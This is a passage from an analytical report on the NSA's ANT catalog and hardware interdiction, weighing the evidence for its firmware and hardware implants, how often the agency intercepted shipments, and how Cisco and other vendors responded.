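The second error is the belief that the NSA had to intercept a shipment to use these tools. Infosec Institute's *A Close Look at the NSA Monitor Catalog* states that the server tools it describes required interdiction and physical access. This is correct for IRONCHEF and GODSURGE, but the catalog page for DEITYBOUNCE lists remote access as an alternative. Only seven entries in the catalog mention interdiction. IRONCHEF, GODSURGE and GINSU required it, while DEITYBOUNCE, IRATEMONK, SWAP and a survey tool called WISTFULTOLL could be installed through either interdiction or remote access.

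Many pages, including those for the COTTONMOUTH implants and FIREWALK, do not give an installation method. Someone had to handle the target's equipment to install these, but that person could have been an employee or a visitor to the building. The JETPLOW page describes remote installation on a firewall that already contained BANANAGLEE, but not how BANANAGLEE got there, which could have been through interdiction.

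### What the pages show about use

The status lines range from "widely deployed" to "prototype," a difference writers often miss when they treat the catalog as a list of things the NSA did. At least eleven pages list a tool as already deployed. Nine of these tools were software or firmware. The other two were NIGHTSTAND, a portable kit for attacking computers over Wi-Fi, and GINSU. The catalog describes only JETPLOW as widely deployed.

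The more dramatic hardware was mostly unfinished or new. FIREWALK was a prototype, and ANT expected the three COTTONMOUTH implants between September 2008 and May 2009. IRONCHEF was ready for delivery, but its page, unlike DEITYBOUNCE's, does not report any use. TAO may have used all of these later, but the catalog does not show whether it did.

Even a status of "deployed" is limited evidence, because the catalog pages do not list victims, dates of operations or numbers of devices, or record how a tool reached its targets. JETPLOW's wide deployment is good evidence that the NSA broke into many Cisco firewalls, but poor evidence that it intercepted many Cisco shipments.

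The tools were also more limited than the news coverage suggested. Each worked only on particular models, and often only with particular software versions, although Appelbaum and colleagues wrote that ANT seemed to have a key for nearly every lock. DEITYBOUNCE worked on four Dell models with six BIOS versions, and the NSA had restricted JETPLOW's availability according to the version of the firewall's operating system. A buyer with an unlisted model was not necessarily safe, because ANT was adding products.

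All of the listed products are long obsolete. Some of the servers were already off the market when Der Spiegel published the catalog, and a reader of Schneier's *IRONCHEF* (2014) joked that the HP model was fit for a museum. A server bought today is unlikely to contain these particular implants.

### What the Persistence Division wanted next

NSA's *S3285/InternProjects* (2015), an internal wiki page of possible projects for interns in the Persistence Division, gives some idea of how the tools developed after the catalog. Der Spiegel published it in January 2015. The page was probably written in 2011 or 2012, since it mentions Windows 7, released in 2009, and plans for Fedora 17 or 18, versions of Linux released in 2012 and 2013. The Intercept dates it to 2007, but that is again the date of the classification manual.

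The projects are ideas, and there is no record of which ones the division completed. But the page also describes tools the division already had, including BERSERKR, a back door in the BIOS that could communicate through a computer's own network card without involving the operating system. This removed one reason to add a radio to a networked server. BERSERKR did not yet support wireless network cards.

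The division wanted to extend IRATEMONK to solid-state drives, which were replacing the hard drives in the catalog, and to investigate whether the technique could work on servers with RAID. According to the page, self-encrypting drives were one of the division's more difficult problems, because their security measures "often thwart" developers trying to modify the firmware.

The most significant proposal for modern servers was GOPHERRAGE, an implant for the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual computers on one physical server. GOPHERRAGE would have been able to read and change the host system's memory and break into the virtual computers. Cloud companies use hypervisors to rent parts of a server to different customers, so an attacker who controlled one could spy on many customers through a single server.

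The page also confirms that interdiction staff regularly used the division's work. The MX team had asked for an upgrade to the USB sticks it used in "interdiction deployments." It wanted one tool that worked on Mac, Linux and Windows machines, which suggests that the team handled different kinds of computers and could not always choose a tool in advance.

Another team, POLITERAIN, was tasked with remotely damaging or destroying opponents' computers, routers and servers by attacking the hardware through low-level software. One proposed project, BARNFIRE, would have erased the BIOS on a brand of server that many rival governments relied on. An implant that can rewrite a server's firmware to spy on it can also be used to disable it, so buyers risk sabotage as well as data theft.

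### What still applies to servers sold in 2025 and 2026

When ANT wrote the catalog, a program with enough control over a server could often rewrite the BIOS, and the processor would run whatever code it found there. Manufacturers have since blocked much of this. Modern servers generally accept a firmware update only if it has the manufacturer's digital signature, a cryptographic mark that no one can forge without the manufacturer's secret key. Servers with Intel's Boot Guard also check the first part of the firmware before running it. Secure Boot then checks the program that loads the operating system.

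If the manufacturer sets up these protections correctly and the owner turns them on, they should stop DEITYBOUNCE and SWAP as the catalog describes them. IRATEMONK's substitute boot record would also fail, because the server would not run unsigned startup code. Two major BIOS suppliers, American Megatrends and Phoenix Technologies, told The Intercept that the attacks in the Snowden documents concerned older systems without current protections. Both companies had an interest in reassuring customers, but their description is fair for the catalog's simpler BIOS implants.

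The protections can fail if the code that performs the checks has flaws. In 2025, the security company Binarly found two serious flaws in Supermicro server motherboards that could let hackers remotely install malicious firmware. According to *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, this firmware would run before the operating system and be impossible to detect or remove without unusual protections. One of the flaws existed because Supermicro's fix for an earlier problem was incomplete.

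The flaws involved the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators control the server remotely. The BMC has its own firmware and usually its own network connection, and it can run while the server is off. An attacker who controls the BMC can do much of what IRONCHEF was designed for, including regaining access to a server after its owner reinstalls the operating system, and doesn't need to add a radio if the BMC's network is reachable. In 2021, researchers discovered a real example, ILObleed, an implant in the management firmware of HP servers.

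The BMC is one of many places an implant could be. The hardware security trainer Joe FitzPatrick told The Intercept that a server has dozens of components with firmware. An internal wiki of the US intelligence agencies lists power supplies, network cards, disk controllers and graphics processors among the parts an attacker could compromise. Checking the main BIOS doesn't necessarily cover the firmware in all these parts.

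Added hardware is also harder to rule out than altered firmware. Signature checks examine code, and a device that copies and inserts traffic at a network socket, as FIREWALK did, doesn't need to change the server's code. Encryption now prevents an eavesdropper from reading much of the network traffic that was readable in 2008, but the eavesdropper can still see which machines communicate and how much data they exchange.

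In 2018, Weaver proposed a more general solution, in which the US government would buy computers that need only a trustworthy central processor and require that American companies make that processor in the United States. A malicious component elsewhere in the machine would then not endanger the system. He cited the iPhone and Boot Guard as evidence that this was practical. The approach would defeat many of the catalog's techniques, but FitzPatrick warned that even perfect hardware can have vulnerable firmware and software, as the Supermicro flaws later showed.

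Trammell Hudson, a researcher who helped discover a series of firmware flaws in Apple laptops, told The Intercept that many systems never receive a firmware update after they ship. An attacker can keep using an old flaw on such a machine for as long as it remains in service, even if the manufacturer released a fix years earlier.

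## Are the documents genuine, and how common was interdiction?

The documents are almost certainly genuine, and the NSA very probably carried out the two interdictions they describe. It is much less clear how often the agency did this. No published document gives a count of interdictions, and there is no public record of anyone presenting a router or server that the NSA altered in transit.

### The NSA's statement and the leaked code

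When Der Spiegel asked about TAO in 2013, NSA officials called the unit "a unique national asset" whose work centered on breaking into computer networks to collect foreign intelligence. They would not discuss specific allegations. Their statement confirmed TAO's existence and general purpose but did not mention interdiction, load stations or the catalog. The officials did not call the documents fake, but this is weak evidence that the documents are genuine, because an agency that refuses to discuss specifics would probably give the same answer about a forgery.

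Better evidence of authenticity came in August 2016, when the Shadow Brokers released a sample of hacking tools and offered to auction the rest. The Intercept (2016) compared the files with an unpublished NSA manual from Snowden's archive. The manual, a draft from 2010 or later, covers FOXACID, the NSA's system of servers for infecting the computers of people who connect to them. One tool, SECONDDATE, redirected targets' web browsers to these servers. The manual includes an instruction to label SECONDDATE infections with a particular 16-character string, and the same string appears in 14 of the Shadow Brokers' files.

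Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told The Intercept that the match was unlikely to be a coincidence. Forgery is also unlikely, because a forger would have needed Snowden's unpublished files to copy the string. The code therefore very probably came from the NSA, and the match is also evidence that the manual in Snowden's archive describes real software. The Daily Dot reported that former NSA employees had also told news outlets the code appeared legitimate.

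The same story is indirectly connected to interdiction. The Intercept published it with several slides from an April 2013 NSA program review that describe SECONDDATE attacks on a state telecommunications company in Pakistan and an internet provider in Lebanon. The slide about the intercepted Chinese order apparently comes from the same review, which would place the 2013 interdiction case alongside accounts of a tool that outsiders have since examined.

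#### The match with the catalog

The string does not authenticate the ANT catalog, which probably came from a different leaker. The evidence for the catalog is that JETPLOW, its firmware implant for Cisco firewalls, is also named in the Shadow Brokers' files, which dated from around 2013 or earlier. Cisco (2016) examined those files and found references to three tools that worked against its firewalls: EXTRABACON, EPICBANANA and JETPLOW. EXTRABACON exploited a flaw that was new to Cisco, and it crashed a firewall when a Cisco employee tried it in a lab. EPICBANANA exploited a flaw that Cisco had fixed in 2011.

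The JETPLOW catalog page is very likely genuine. The name alone is weak evidence, because a hoaxer could have copied it from the page, which had been public for more than two years, or from *JETPLOW* (Schneier, 2014), which reprinted the text. But the files exploited a flaw that Cisco itself had not found, and a hoaxer could not have learned how to do that from the catalog, which contains no code. The files also included the SECONDDATE programs with the NSA's own label. If the JETPLOW page is genuine, the other 48 pages are more credible too, since they were released with it and have the same format.

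None of this is evidence of interdiction. EXTRABACON and EPICBANANA both worked over a network, although an attacker needed a password or similar credential to use them. Cisco described JETPLOW as a persistent version of EPICBANANA, which suggests that the NSA used the two together. The NSA likely got into Cisco firewalls with EPICBANANA, a step the catalog doesn't explain, and then used JETPLOW to make its access permanent. It could therefore probably install JETPLOW, the best-confirmed network tool in the catalog, without touching a shipment.

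Snowden suggested on Twitter that a rival had taken the files from a server the NSA used for attacks, after someone at the agency failed to remove them. If he was right, the NSA was using the tools in operations and not just developing them, but this use was again over the internet.

#### The keystroke recorder

Another match involves the source code of a keystroke recorder, which was among documents Der Spiegel published in January 2015, the month it republished the 2010 interdiction article with fewer redactions. *Spying Program Leaked By Snowden is Tied To Campaign in Many Countries* (Menn, 2015) reported that researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had found much of the same code on machines infected with Regin, a large suite of spying tools. They had found it before Der Spiegel published its copy, so nobody could have created the match by copying the magazine. The match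 supports the authenticity of the material Der Spiegel was publishing at the time, but the keystroke recorder has no known connection to shipments.

### What Kaspersky found

In February 2015 Kaspersky described a hacking operation that it named the Equation Group because of the hackers' fondness for encryption. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) counted more than 500 victims in over 30 countries. Because the malware could delete itself, the report estimated that there had probably been tens of thousands of victims over the years. Kaspersky did not name the country responsible, but it found the code name GROK in the malware, and the same name appears in documents that Der Spiegel had already published.

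#### Altered hard drives

Kaspersky recovered two versions of a module that rewrote the firmware of hard drives and created a hidden storage area on them. The older version, apparently from 2010, worked on drives from Maxtor, Seagate, Western Digital and Samsung, the same four brands that the ANT catalog lists for IRATEMONK, a hard drive implant.

The newer version, apparently from 2013, covered more manufacturers. Its list includes Micron's C300 and M4 solid-state drives. The Persistence Division had wanted to extend IRATEMONK to such drives, so if the Equation Group was the NSA, the agency seems to have gone ahead.

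A former NSA employee told Reuters that Kaspersky's analysis was correct, in a report carried by Lincoln Daily News (2015). Another former intelligence operative confirmed that the NSA had developed a way of hiding spyware in hard drives, but did not know which operations used it. Schneier (2015) quotes that part of the Reuters report in *The Equation Group's Sophisticated Hacking and Exploitation Tools*. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency was aware of Kaspersky's findings but would not comment publicly (VOA, 2015). Both former officials were anonymous, but their accounts agree with the technical evidence.

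Kaspersky's findings are good evidence that the catalog's hard drive implant was real and that someone used it, but they do not show that anyone installed it during shipment. The module was a plug-in that could rewrite the drive from malware already running on the victim's computer. Kaspersky found it on only a few victims' machines and concluded that the hackers probably kept it for the most valuable targets or for very unusual circumstances.

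The findings leave open whether the NSA was altering routers. All the malware that Kaspersky had collected from the group was for Windows, although there were signs of a version for Apple computers. Kaspersky's security software runs on computers, not routers, so it would have been unlikely to detect an implant in a telephone company's network equipment.

#### The disc from Houston

Kaspersky also discovered a malicious CD-ROM that some participants in a 2009 scientific conference in Houston had received in the mail after the event. It contained conference materials and a slideshow of photographs. The slideshow played as expected, but inserting the disc also started a hidden program that tried to take control of the computer through three flaws in Windows, two of them unknown to Microsoft at the time. The program then tried to install DoubleFantasy, an implant that checked whether a victim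 was worth further attention. The program was built in December 2009 and would not install the implant after July 1, 2010.

Kaspersky called this interdiction and thought the attackers had intercepted the discs and replaced them with infected copies. It did not believe the organizers had infected the discs on purpose, but it did not know how the attackers had done it. They could have swapped discs in the mail, altered the master copy at the company that duplicated the discs, or hacked the organizers' computers before any discs were made. Only a swap in the mail would be interdiction in the NSA's sense. The attackers must have had the real slideshow at some point, which is possible under all three explanations.

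If the attackers did intercept the discs, this is the closest outsiders have come to examining the product of an interdiction by this group. But tampering with a disc is much easier than tampering with a router, because nobody has to open the equipment, install anything inside it or reproduce a manufacturer's packaging. In a separate article on the disc, also titled *Equation Group*, the company called the attack "a rare and unusual operation" and presumed that the hackers used such methods only for important victims they could not reach any other way. The NSA gave a similar reason for its own supply chain operations.

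Kaspersky also found an Oracle installation disc that carried an older implant along with the genuine software. Kaspersky did not say who received the disc or how the attackers had altered it.

### Did the NSA carry out the interdictions it described?

A genuine document can still contain exaggerations. For the Syrian and Chinese orders, the only evidence that the operations took place is what NSA staff wrote about them. There is no public record of either buyer confirming that it received altered equipment.

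There are nevertheless good reasons to believe the accounts. They were written for colleagues, some of whom had worked on the operations and would have recognized a false one. They also describe the same basic practice despite coming from different parts of the agency. The head of a TAO office wrote the 2010 article, while the 2013 slide comes from a review of work to develop new sources of signals intelligence.

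Routine paperwork is even more persuasive, because the staff who wrote it had no reason to impress anyone. The NSA would probably not have needed secrecy rules for supply chain operations, or better USB sticks for its interdiction staff, if it did not intercept shipments.

Even if the photographs showed a training exercise, as John Chambers, then Cisco's chief executive, suggested, that would not undermine the written account of the Syrian operation.

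The accounts are less reliable about results, because the 2010 article was partly an advertisement for its author's office. The claim that the NSA intercepted the Syrian equipment is therefore more credible than the claim that the operation was a great success.

### The missing physical evidence

CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses* reports that in March 2015 John Stewart, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, was asked whether the company had ever identified strange hardware inside its products. He replied, "No, we couldn't," and said only the NSA would know for sure. His answer suggests that Cisco had not found an implant and that he doubted the company could have identified one with certainty. It does not show that Cisco had examined any equipment the NSA had intercepted.

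The hardware security trainer Joe FitzPatrick is more definite. In his undated essay *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?*, he writes that people regularly find card skimmers, keystroke loggers and similar devices, "but we've never actually seen deployed hardware backdoors in servers." He tells readers who think they have found one that they could be the first to publish full details of a malicious hardware implant. His remark covers only added components, whereas most of the catalog's tools for servers and network equipment were firmware.

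Several things could explain the lack of a recovered device. The NSA may have altered very few, and most may have gone to buyers who had no interest in publicity. A government that finds an implant in its classified telephone network has good reason to study it quietly, and perhaps to use it to feed the NSA false information. Buyers may also have missed the tampering. In a classified 2009 assessment, which The Intercept published, the US intelligence agencies admitted that they lacked the access and technology to detect supply chain tampering reliably, and complained that victims and investigators were unwilling to report incidents. If those agencies could not reliably find tampered equipment, other buyers' failure to find any proves little.

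If the NSA had altered equipment on a very large scale, however, somebody would probably have found and published an example by now. Cisco router owners have known about the practice since May 2014, and many security researchers would have been eager to find one.

#### How rare are firmware attacks?

In 2019, Trammell Hudson told The Intercept that it was puzzling that researchers had not found more firmware attacks. He said the only public disclosure of compromised firmware in actual use was Kaspersky's discovery of the hard drive module. He suggested that either the industry was not very good at detecting such attacks or attackers used them only in very carefully targeted operations.

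Hudson's count was already too low, because in 2015 the security company Mandiant had found altered system software in 14 Cisco routers in Ukraine, the Philippines, Mexico and India. Mandiant named the implant SYNful Knock. Cisco confirmed that the attackers had not used any flaw in the product, so they must have got in another way, such as with an administrator's password or physical access to the router. Schneier, in *SYNful Knock Attack Against Cisco Routers*, thought it was the kind of attack to expect from a government eavesdropping agency, and noted that the NSA likes to attack routers. These routers are the nearest thing to a recovered example of the kind the 2010 article describes, but there is no public proof of who was responsible, and nothing connects them to an intercepted shipment.

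Researchers had also found LoJax, an implant in PC motherboard firmware, in 2018. Later discoveries included MosaicRegressor in 2020, ILObleed in HP servers in 2021, and MoonBounce and CosmicStrand in 2022. Known firmware attacks are still few compared with ordinary malware, but there are now several examples instead of Hudson's one. The later discoveries make his first explanation more plausible, since researchers found more cases once they had better tools and a reason to look. None of these discoveries has produced public evidence of an NSA interdiction.

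### How often did the NSA intercept shipments?

Der Spiegel's 2013 figures on the scale of TAO's work are 258 targets by the mid-2000s, 279 operations in 2010 and a projected 85,000 infiltrated computers by the end of 2013. They measure different things, and none is a count of interdictions.

A target could be a single person or a whole ministry, and TAO could have reached it by any method, so the figure of 258 can't be used to estimate how many packages the NSA opened. The figure also covers a period several years before the Syrian operation.

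If TAO counted each interdiction as a separate operation, the 279 operations would be an upper limit on interdictions in 2010, and the actual number must have been far lower because TAO also did a great deal of remote hacking. But the article does not define an operation, and one operation could clearly involve many devices. Even if TAO had conducted 279 operations every year from its founding in 1997 through 2013, each would have had to account for about 18 computers to reach a total of 85,000. An operation against one buyer could likewise have covered several shipments.

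The projection of 85,000 computers is more useful, because Der Spiegel reported that TAO installed "by far the majority" of these implants over the internet. If that means 90 to 99 percent, TAO infected 850 to 8,500 computers in other ways. Interdiction would account for only some of these, since agents, visitors and traveling teams could also install implants by hand. The percentages are a guess, and the projection may not have included routers.

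Kaspersky's research provides a rough check on the total. The company found what appeared to be serial numbers in the Equation Group's malware and, assuming they rose steadily, estimated that the hackers infected about 2,000 users a month in 2008. At that rate, the hackers would have reached 85,000 in about three and a half years. Some victims may not have stayed infected for long, but the estimate suggests that the budget figure is about the right size.

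The growth in the number of implants also indicates that TAO relied on automated hacking to install them. In 2004 the unit was monitoring 100 to 150 active implants, so the projection for 2013 was more than 500 times as high. TAO's staff was growing far more slowly. Its San Antonio branch had fewer than 60 TAO specialists in 2008 and expected to have 270 by 2015. According to an NSA presentation cited by Der Spiegel, certain missions using QUANTUM, a set of tools for attacking people as they browsed the web, succeeded up to 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for infected emails. With methods like these, the NSA had little reason to intercept a package unless the target was hard to reach online.

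The documents describe two interdictions in some detail. There were certainly more, because the 2010 article refers to shipments to targets "throughout the world" and TAO had staff and tools for interdiction. The evidence fits dozens or hundreds of interdictions over the years better than many thousands, but this is a judgment based on how much work each one took, and no document confirms it.

#### "Most productive operations"

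The best-known evidence that interdiction was common is an NSA official's description of these operations as "some of the most productive operations in TAO." But the official was describing their value, not their number, and called them productive because they gave the NSA access in advance to networks that were hard to enter. A single success like the one in Syria could be very productive even if TAO attempted few others.

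The official was also praising the office's own work, and the article does not compare interdiction with TAO's other methods or give any figures. In a 2007 presentation, TAO similarly credited its covert hacking of software and firmware with some of the intelligence agencies' "most significant successes." But that hacking included remote installation as well as interdiction, and TAO was again describing its own work.

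News reports made the practice sound more common than the documents do. Der Spiegel wrote that TAO "can divert" a delivery when a target orders a computer. The Verge's version, which Statewatch reproduces, said the NSA "routinely and secretly intercepts shipping deliveries," but no published document supports the word "routinely." AP's *NSA Intercepts Computer Deliveries* attributed the "most productive operations" to the NSA as a whole, although the 2010 article compared interdiction only with TAO's other work.

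Schneier described the NSA's use of these techniques more accurately in 2015, when he called it "targeted surveillance" and wrote that nothing implied the agency was doing this to every computer, router or hard drive. The Intercept similarly wrote in 2019 that supply chain attacks seemed to be rare compared with malicious emails and other attacks over the internet.

All of this evidence is old. The newest of Snowden's documents date from 2013, the catalog is older, and the Shadow Brokers' files stop at around 2013. No published figure covers any later year. The NSA may since have intercepted fewer shipments, because buyers became more suspicious and manufacturers made firmware harder to alter, or more, because the spread of encryption made controlling a device more valuable than tapping a cable.

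## How did Cisco and other vendors respond?

The vendors denied helping the NSA, and Cisco went further than the others. It investigated its firewalls, complained to President Obama and shipped some customers' equipment to addresses unconnected to those customers. These steps made some interdictions harder, but there is no public record of the US government agreeing to stop.

### The denials of December 2013

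Most of the companies responded to the ANT catalog within days of Der Spiegel's articles. The photograph of an opened Cisco package did not appear until the following May.

As Appelbaum and colleagues reported, Cisco told the magazine that it did not work with any government to modify its equipment or add back doors. Western Digital, Juniper and Huawei said they had no knowledge of such modifications. Dell first replied that it complied with the laws of all the countries where it operated, which is not a denial, since a law could require a company to help an intelligence agency.

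Dell soon issued a clearer statement. *Cisco, Dell, Others Push Back at NSA Spying* (Burt, 2014) reports that Dell's chief security officer, John McClurg, wrote that the company did not work with any government to make its products vulnerable, and specifically ruled out software implants and back doors.

Juniper issued a longer statement, which a reader posted in a comment on Schneier's *STUCCOMONTANA* (2014). The company said it was not aware of any BIOS implants in its products and had not helped anyone create them. The reader called this an "awkward non-denial," but another replied that it sounded like a denial. Juniper did deny helping, but it did not rule out that its products contained implants.

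Apple said it had never worked with the NSA to create a back door in any product and had not known about the program. Appelbaum had said publicly that he suspected Apple had helped, though he couldn't prove it. According to Fortune (2013), he pointed to the NSA's claim that its attempts to put implants on Apple's mobile devices always succeeded. He reasoned that either the NSA had a huge collection of flaws in Apple's products or Apple had sabotaged them itself, but he wasn't sure which. The NSA's claim is weak evidence against Apple, because the catalog's iPhone implant was still in development and the NSA planned to install the first version through close access to the phone.

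Huawei's *Security Notice-Statement About the Networking Equipment Infiltration Article in Der Spiegel* (2013) announced a detailed investigation and promised a public advisory if the company found a vulnerability.

All these denials could be true even if the NSA intercepted the companies' products, because it altered them after they had left the factory.

### Cisco's search for JETPLOW

In its first security notice, Cisco said that Der Spiegel's article did not discuss or disclose any vulnerabilities in Cisco products. Clay Kossmeyer (2013), a member of Cisco's product security team, joined a discussion of the news on a mailing list for network operators. Another participant, Randy Bush, called Cisco's statement disingenuous because the NSA's document described JETPLOW, an implant for Cisco firewalls. Cisco then revised the notice to say that the article had not disclosed any *specific*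 vulnerability.

John Stewart, Cisco's chief security officer, answered customers in the comments on Cisco's blog. He wrote that the company was under no secret US government orders and, to the best of his knowledge, had not been in the 11 years he could speak for. He said Cisco had not known about JETPLOW until Der Spiegel published it, and denied that the company had given the government source code in exchange for permission to export. He admitted that there were no real forensic tools for examining routers and firewalls, and said Cisco was building some.

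Cisco opened a formal investigation on December 30, 2013, and closed it on March 13, 2014. According to Cisco's notice on the Der Spiegel article (2013), the company asked the magazine and the US government for more information, but no further details emerged. The investigators concentrated on the ASA firewalls because Cisco no longer supported the older PIX models. They reviewed development and supply chain procedures, past customer support data, and operating data from firewalls in use around the world. With advice from outside experts, Cisco staff also tested every existing ASA model. They found no evidence of tampering in the BIOS, operating system or applications.

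The investigation provided better evidence about Cisco's own products than about its customers' firewalls. The NSA put JETPLOW on particular targets' firewalls, so a test unit that had never belonged to a target would not have contained it. The investigation also missed the flaw in Cisco's firewalls that the Shadow Brokers' files exposed in 2016.

Juniper also examined the files and confirmed that they contained an attack on its NetScreen firewalls, according to International Business Times' *Juniper Networks confirms its NetScreen firewalls are vulnerable to leaked NSA exploits*. The attack targeted the boot loader, the code that starts the device, and did not appear to exploit a flaw in the operating system. Juniper may well have been telling the truth in 2013 when it said it was not aware of any implants, but its customers could not conclude from this that there were none.

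### Cisco's appeal to the government

Greenwald's book, which included the photograph of the Cisco package, came out on May 13, 2014. The same day, Cisco's general counsel, Mark Chandler, responded on the company's blog. He repeated that Cisco did not work with any government to weaken its products, and argued that the US government had treated the company unfairly. Cisco obeyed US laws restricting exports to certain customers and destinations. In return, he wrote, the government should not interfere with "the lawful delivery of our products," which should reach customers exactly as Cisco made them.

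Chandler argued from fairness more than law, and did not name any law that the NSA had broken. His argument also covered only lawful deliveries. The United States had restricted most exports to Syria since 2004, so the argument might not have applied to the shipment to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment if that shipment was unlicensed. The manufacturer of the equipment is unknown, and so is whether it had a license.

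Chandler asked for several rules:

- Governments should promptly report security flaws they find to the manufacturer, unless a court approves a temporary delay.
- They should not stop anyone else from reporting flaws.
- They should not interfere with companies that are lawfully delivering internet equipment.
- They should set clear standards for customer data held by American companies' foreign subsidiaries.

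Without such rules, he warned, customers would look for products that they believed, rightly or wrongly, were out of governments' reach.

Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to Obama on May 15. *In Letter to Obama, Cisco CEO Complains About NSA Allegations* (Hesseldahl, 2014) quotes the letter at length. Chambers pointed out that Cisco shipped products from inside and outside the United States, and warned that the NSA's actions, if the reports were true, would undermine confidence in the whole industry. "We simply cannot operate this way," he wrote. He asked for new "rules of the road" that would protect national security while meeting the needs of global commerce, according to *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance* (Scuiletti, 2014).

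Other Cisco statements were more guarded about whether the interceptions had happened. Cisco spokesman Nigel Glennie said in TechRadar's *If the US government tapped Cisco routers* that if they had, it was "without Cisco's knowledge or permission." This went further than the earlier denials because it covered tampering after a product left Cisco as well as back doors that Cisco might have built.

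On May 16, Cisco published *Customer Recommendations*, an advisory for worried customers. Cisco had reviewed the new material and found that it did not identify specific Cisco products, describe how the NSA intercepted or altered equipment, or reveal any new vulnerabilities. The advisory therefore gave general advice, such as securing network equipment and watching for unexpected traffic. Cisco was right that an engineer could not have used the NSA article to find or fix a flaw. But interdiction doesn't require a flaw in the product, so the lack of one gave customers awaiting deliveries little reassurance.

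#### Was the photograph a training exercise?

Reporters asked Chambers about the photograph at a Cisco conference in San Francisco on May 20. According to Network Computing's *NSA Reports Prompt Chambers To Ask Obama For Changes*, he said that if the allegations were true, "it could very likely have been a training exercise."

Chambers gave no evidence for this, and the NSA article that contains the photographs is evidence against it. The caption describes the packages as intercepted. The text describes intercepting shipments to targets around the world as an established practice, then gives an example in which a beacon called back after several months. Chambers could have read all of this in Greenwald's book.

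The argument became weaker still in January 2015, when Der Spiegel published the version that named the Syrian company. *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) reprints the passage. The NSA would have had no reason to survey a real telephone company's network for an exercise in opening boxes. Someone may still have staged the photographs, since nothing links them to the Syrian order. Even then, the NSA would presumably have trained staff to open Cisco packages because it expected to intercept some.

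### What Cisco did to protect shipments

The May 2014 advisory lists several protections that Cisco used in some combination along its supply chain, including real-time transport tracking, tamper-resistant packaging and labels, anti-counterfeiting chips, and a permanent identity given to each device during testing. Cisco published the list three days after the book came out, so it was probably describing existing practice. In August 2014, Chambers responded to the disclosures with further promises, telling CRN, a magazine for technology resellers, that Cisco would make its equipment "very difficult to tamper with" and would tell customers if it found that anyone, including a government, had broken into their systems.

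The best-known measure became public on March 18, 2015, when Stewart spoke at a Cisco conference in Melbourne. The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015) quotes him as saying that Cisco shipped equipment for its most worried customers to an address unconnected to them. Some other customers drove to a distributor to collect their equipment. The phrase "empty houses" in the headline is the reporter's description, and Stewart does not say in the quoted remarks what kind of addresses Cisco used.

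Each measure could disrupt a different step of an interdiction:

| Measure | Step it could disrupt | How the NSA could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated delivery address | Picking out the target's package | By learning the address from hacked emails |
| Collection by the customer | Taking the package from a carrier | By reaching it before it gets to the distributor |
| Transport tracking | Diverting the package unnoticed | By making the delay look like a customs check |
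| Tamper-resistant packaging | Opening and repacking the box | By copying or buying the packaging |
| Anti-counterfeiting chip | Replacing the device with a fake | By altering the genuine device |
| Hardware that checks software at startup | Altering the firmware | By using a flaw in the check, or adding a separate component |

#### Unrelated addresses

Stewart said an agency that did not know which router was going to its target would "have to target all of them." That would seriously hinder the NSA's method, which in both documented cases was to start with a buyer and look for that buyer's order.

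Shipping to a different address would work only if that address stayed secret. For the Chinese order, the NSA hacked the computers of support personnel and obtained documents about the shipment. Anyone reading their emails might also have seen the arrangements for a different address. Somebody would then have had to move the equipment from that address to the buyer, creating another opportunity to intercept it.

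Stewart did not claim the method was foolproof. In an account of his talk carried by MacSurfer, he said that Cisco had no control over equipment once it had given it to a carrier such as DHL or FedEx. The same account describes the risk as low for most customers.

#### Packaging and chips

In the Chinese case, the NSA had already used stolen documents to duplicate the original packing. A reader of Chandler's post suggested that it would be simpler to destroy the packaging and buy more from the company that made it. Seals would still have added work, and a mistake in copying them could have alerted the buyer.

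Anti-counterfeiting chips are a poor defense against interdiction, because an intercepted router is genuine and would pass the check. A chip that checks the device's software is more useful, but it can also fail. Cisco (2019) disclosed a flaw in its hardware-based Secure Boot system that affected multiple products. An attacker logged in with high-level privileges could write altered firmware to a component that Secure Boot relied on. Agents who had a new router before its owner set a password could probably have logged in with those privileges.

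#### Suppliers and inspections

Cisco owned no factories and had about 25,000 suppliers, according to CIO's *How Cisco is trying to keep NSA spies out of its gear* (2015). It wrote them a security standard with 184 requirements, covering topics such as staff training and access to designs. The standard could reduce the risk of tampering during manufacturing, but interdiction happens later, during shipping.

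In October 2015, Cisco also announced the Technology Verification Service, which it described as a way for customers to review its hardware, software and firmware (Cisco, 2015). Customers had to pay, and US export controls applied. The service was a change from a year earlier, when Chambers told CRN that Cisco did not share its core software because anyone who had it could eventually work out how to break it.

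This kind of inspection is meant to address the suspicion that Cisco had built in a back door. It can't protect a shipment, because a customer may inspect a clean router in North Carolina and later receive a different one that someone has altered. It is also a limited check on Cisco itself. Joe Skorupa, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CIO that a router might contain 30 million lines of code, which nobody could completely vet.

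None of these measures would have had much effect on TAO's hacking over the internet, which accounted for most of its implants.

### Were the vendors complicit?

There is no evidence that a vendor helped the NSA intercept its shipments. Appelbaum and colleagues saw no documents suggesting that the companies in the catalog had helped the agency or known about its tools.

The Chinese case is evidence that the NSA did not rely on the manufacturer. A cooperative vendor could have provided the delivery date and a spare box, so the agency would not have needed to hack anyone's computer to get them. The Syrian case is less clear, because the NSA article doesn't explain how the agency learned of the purchase.

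Some customers thought Cisco must have been involved. One reader of Chandler's post asked how the government could have known about a sale unless Cisco had reported it, though the Chinese case shows one way it could have. Another reader asked why Cisco had not found implants in faulty products that customers returned. But the NSA may have altered very few devices, and Cisco did not know what an implant would look like.

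Other readers doubted that Stewart could tell the truth even if he wanted to, because a secret court order might have required the company to help and forbidden it to say so. Stewart replied that staying silent about an order is different from stating publicly that none exists. This is a reasonable point, because a senior executive who volunteers a specific falsehood risks far more than one who declines to comment. His argument doesn't rule out that a few employees were helping without his knowledge.

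In *NSA able to compromise Cisco, Juniper, Huawei switches*, a contributor to the operators' mailing list who had known most of Cisco's main software architects before 2009 argued that none of them would have agreed to a hidden back door, because they knew someone would eventually find and exploit it. The contributor made a partial exception for lawful intercept, the features that let telephone and internet companies carry out legally authorized wiretaps. The argument is persuasive about the architects, but it doesn't rule out a back door added by other Cisco employees.

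#### Cooperation in other NSA programs

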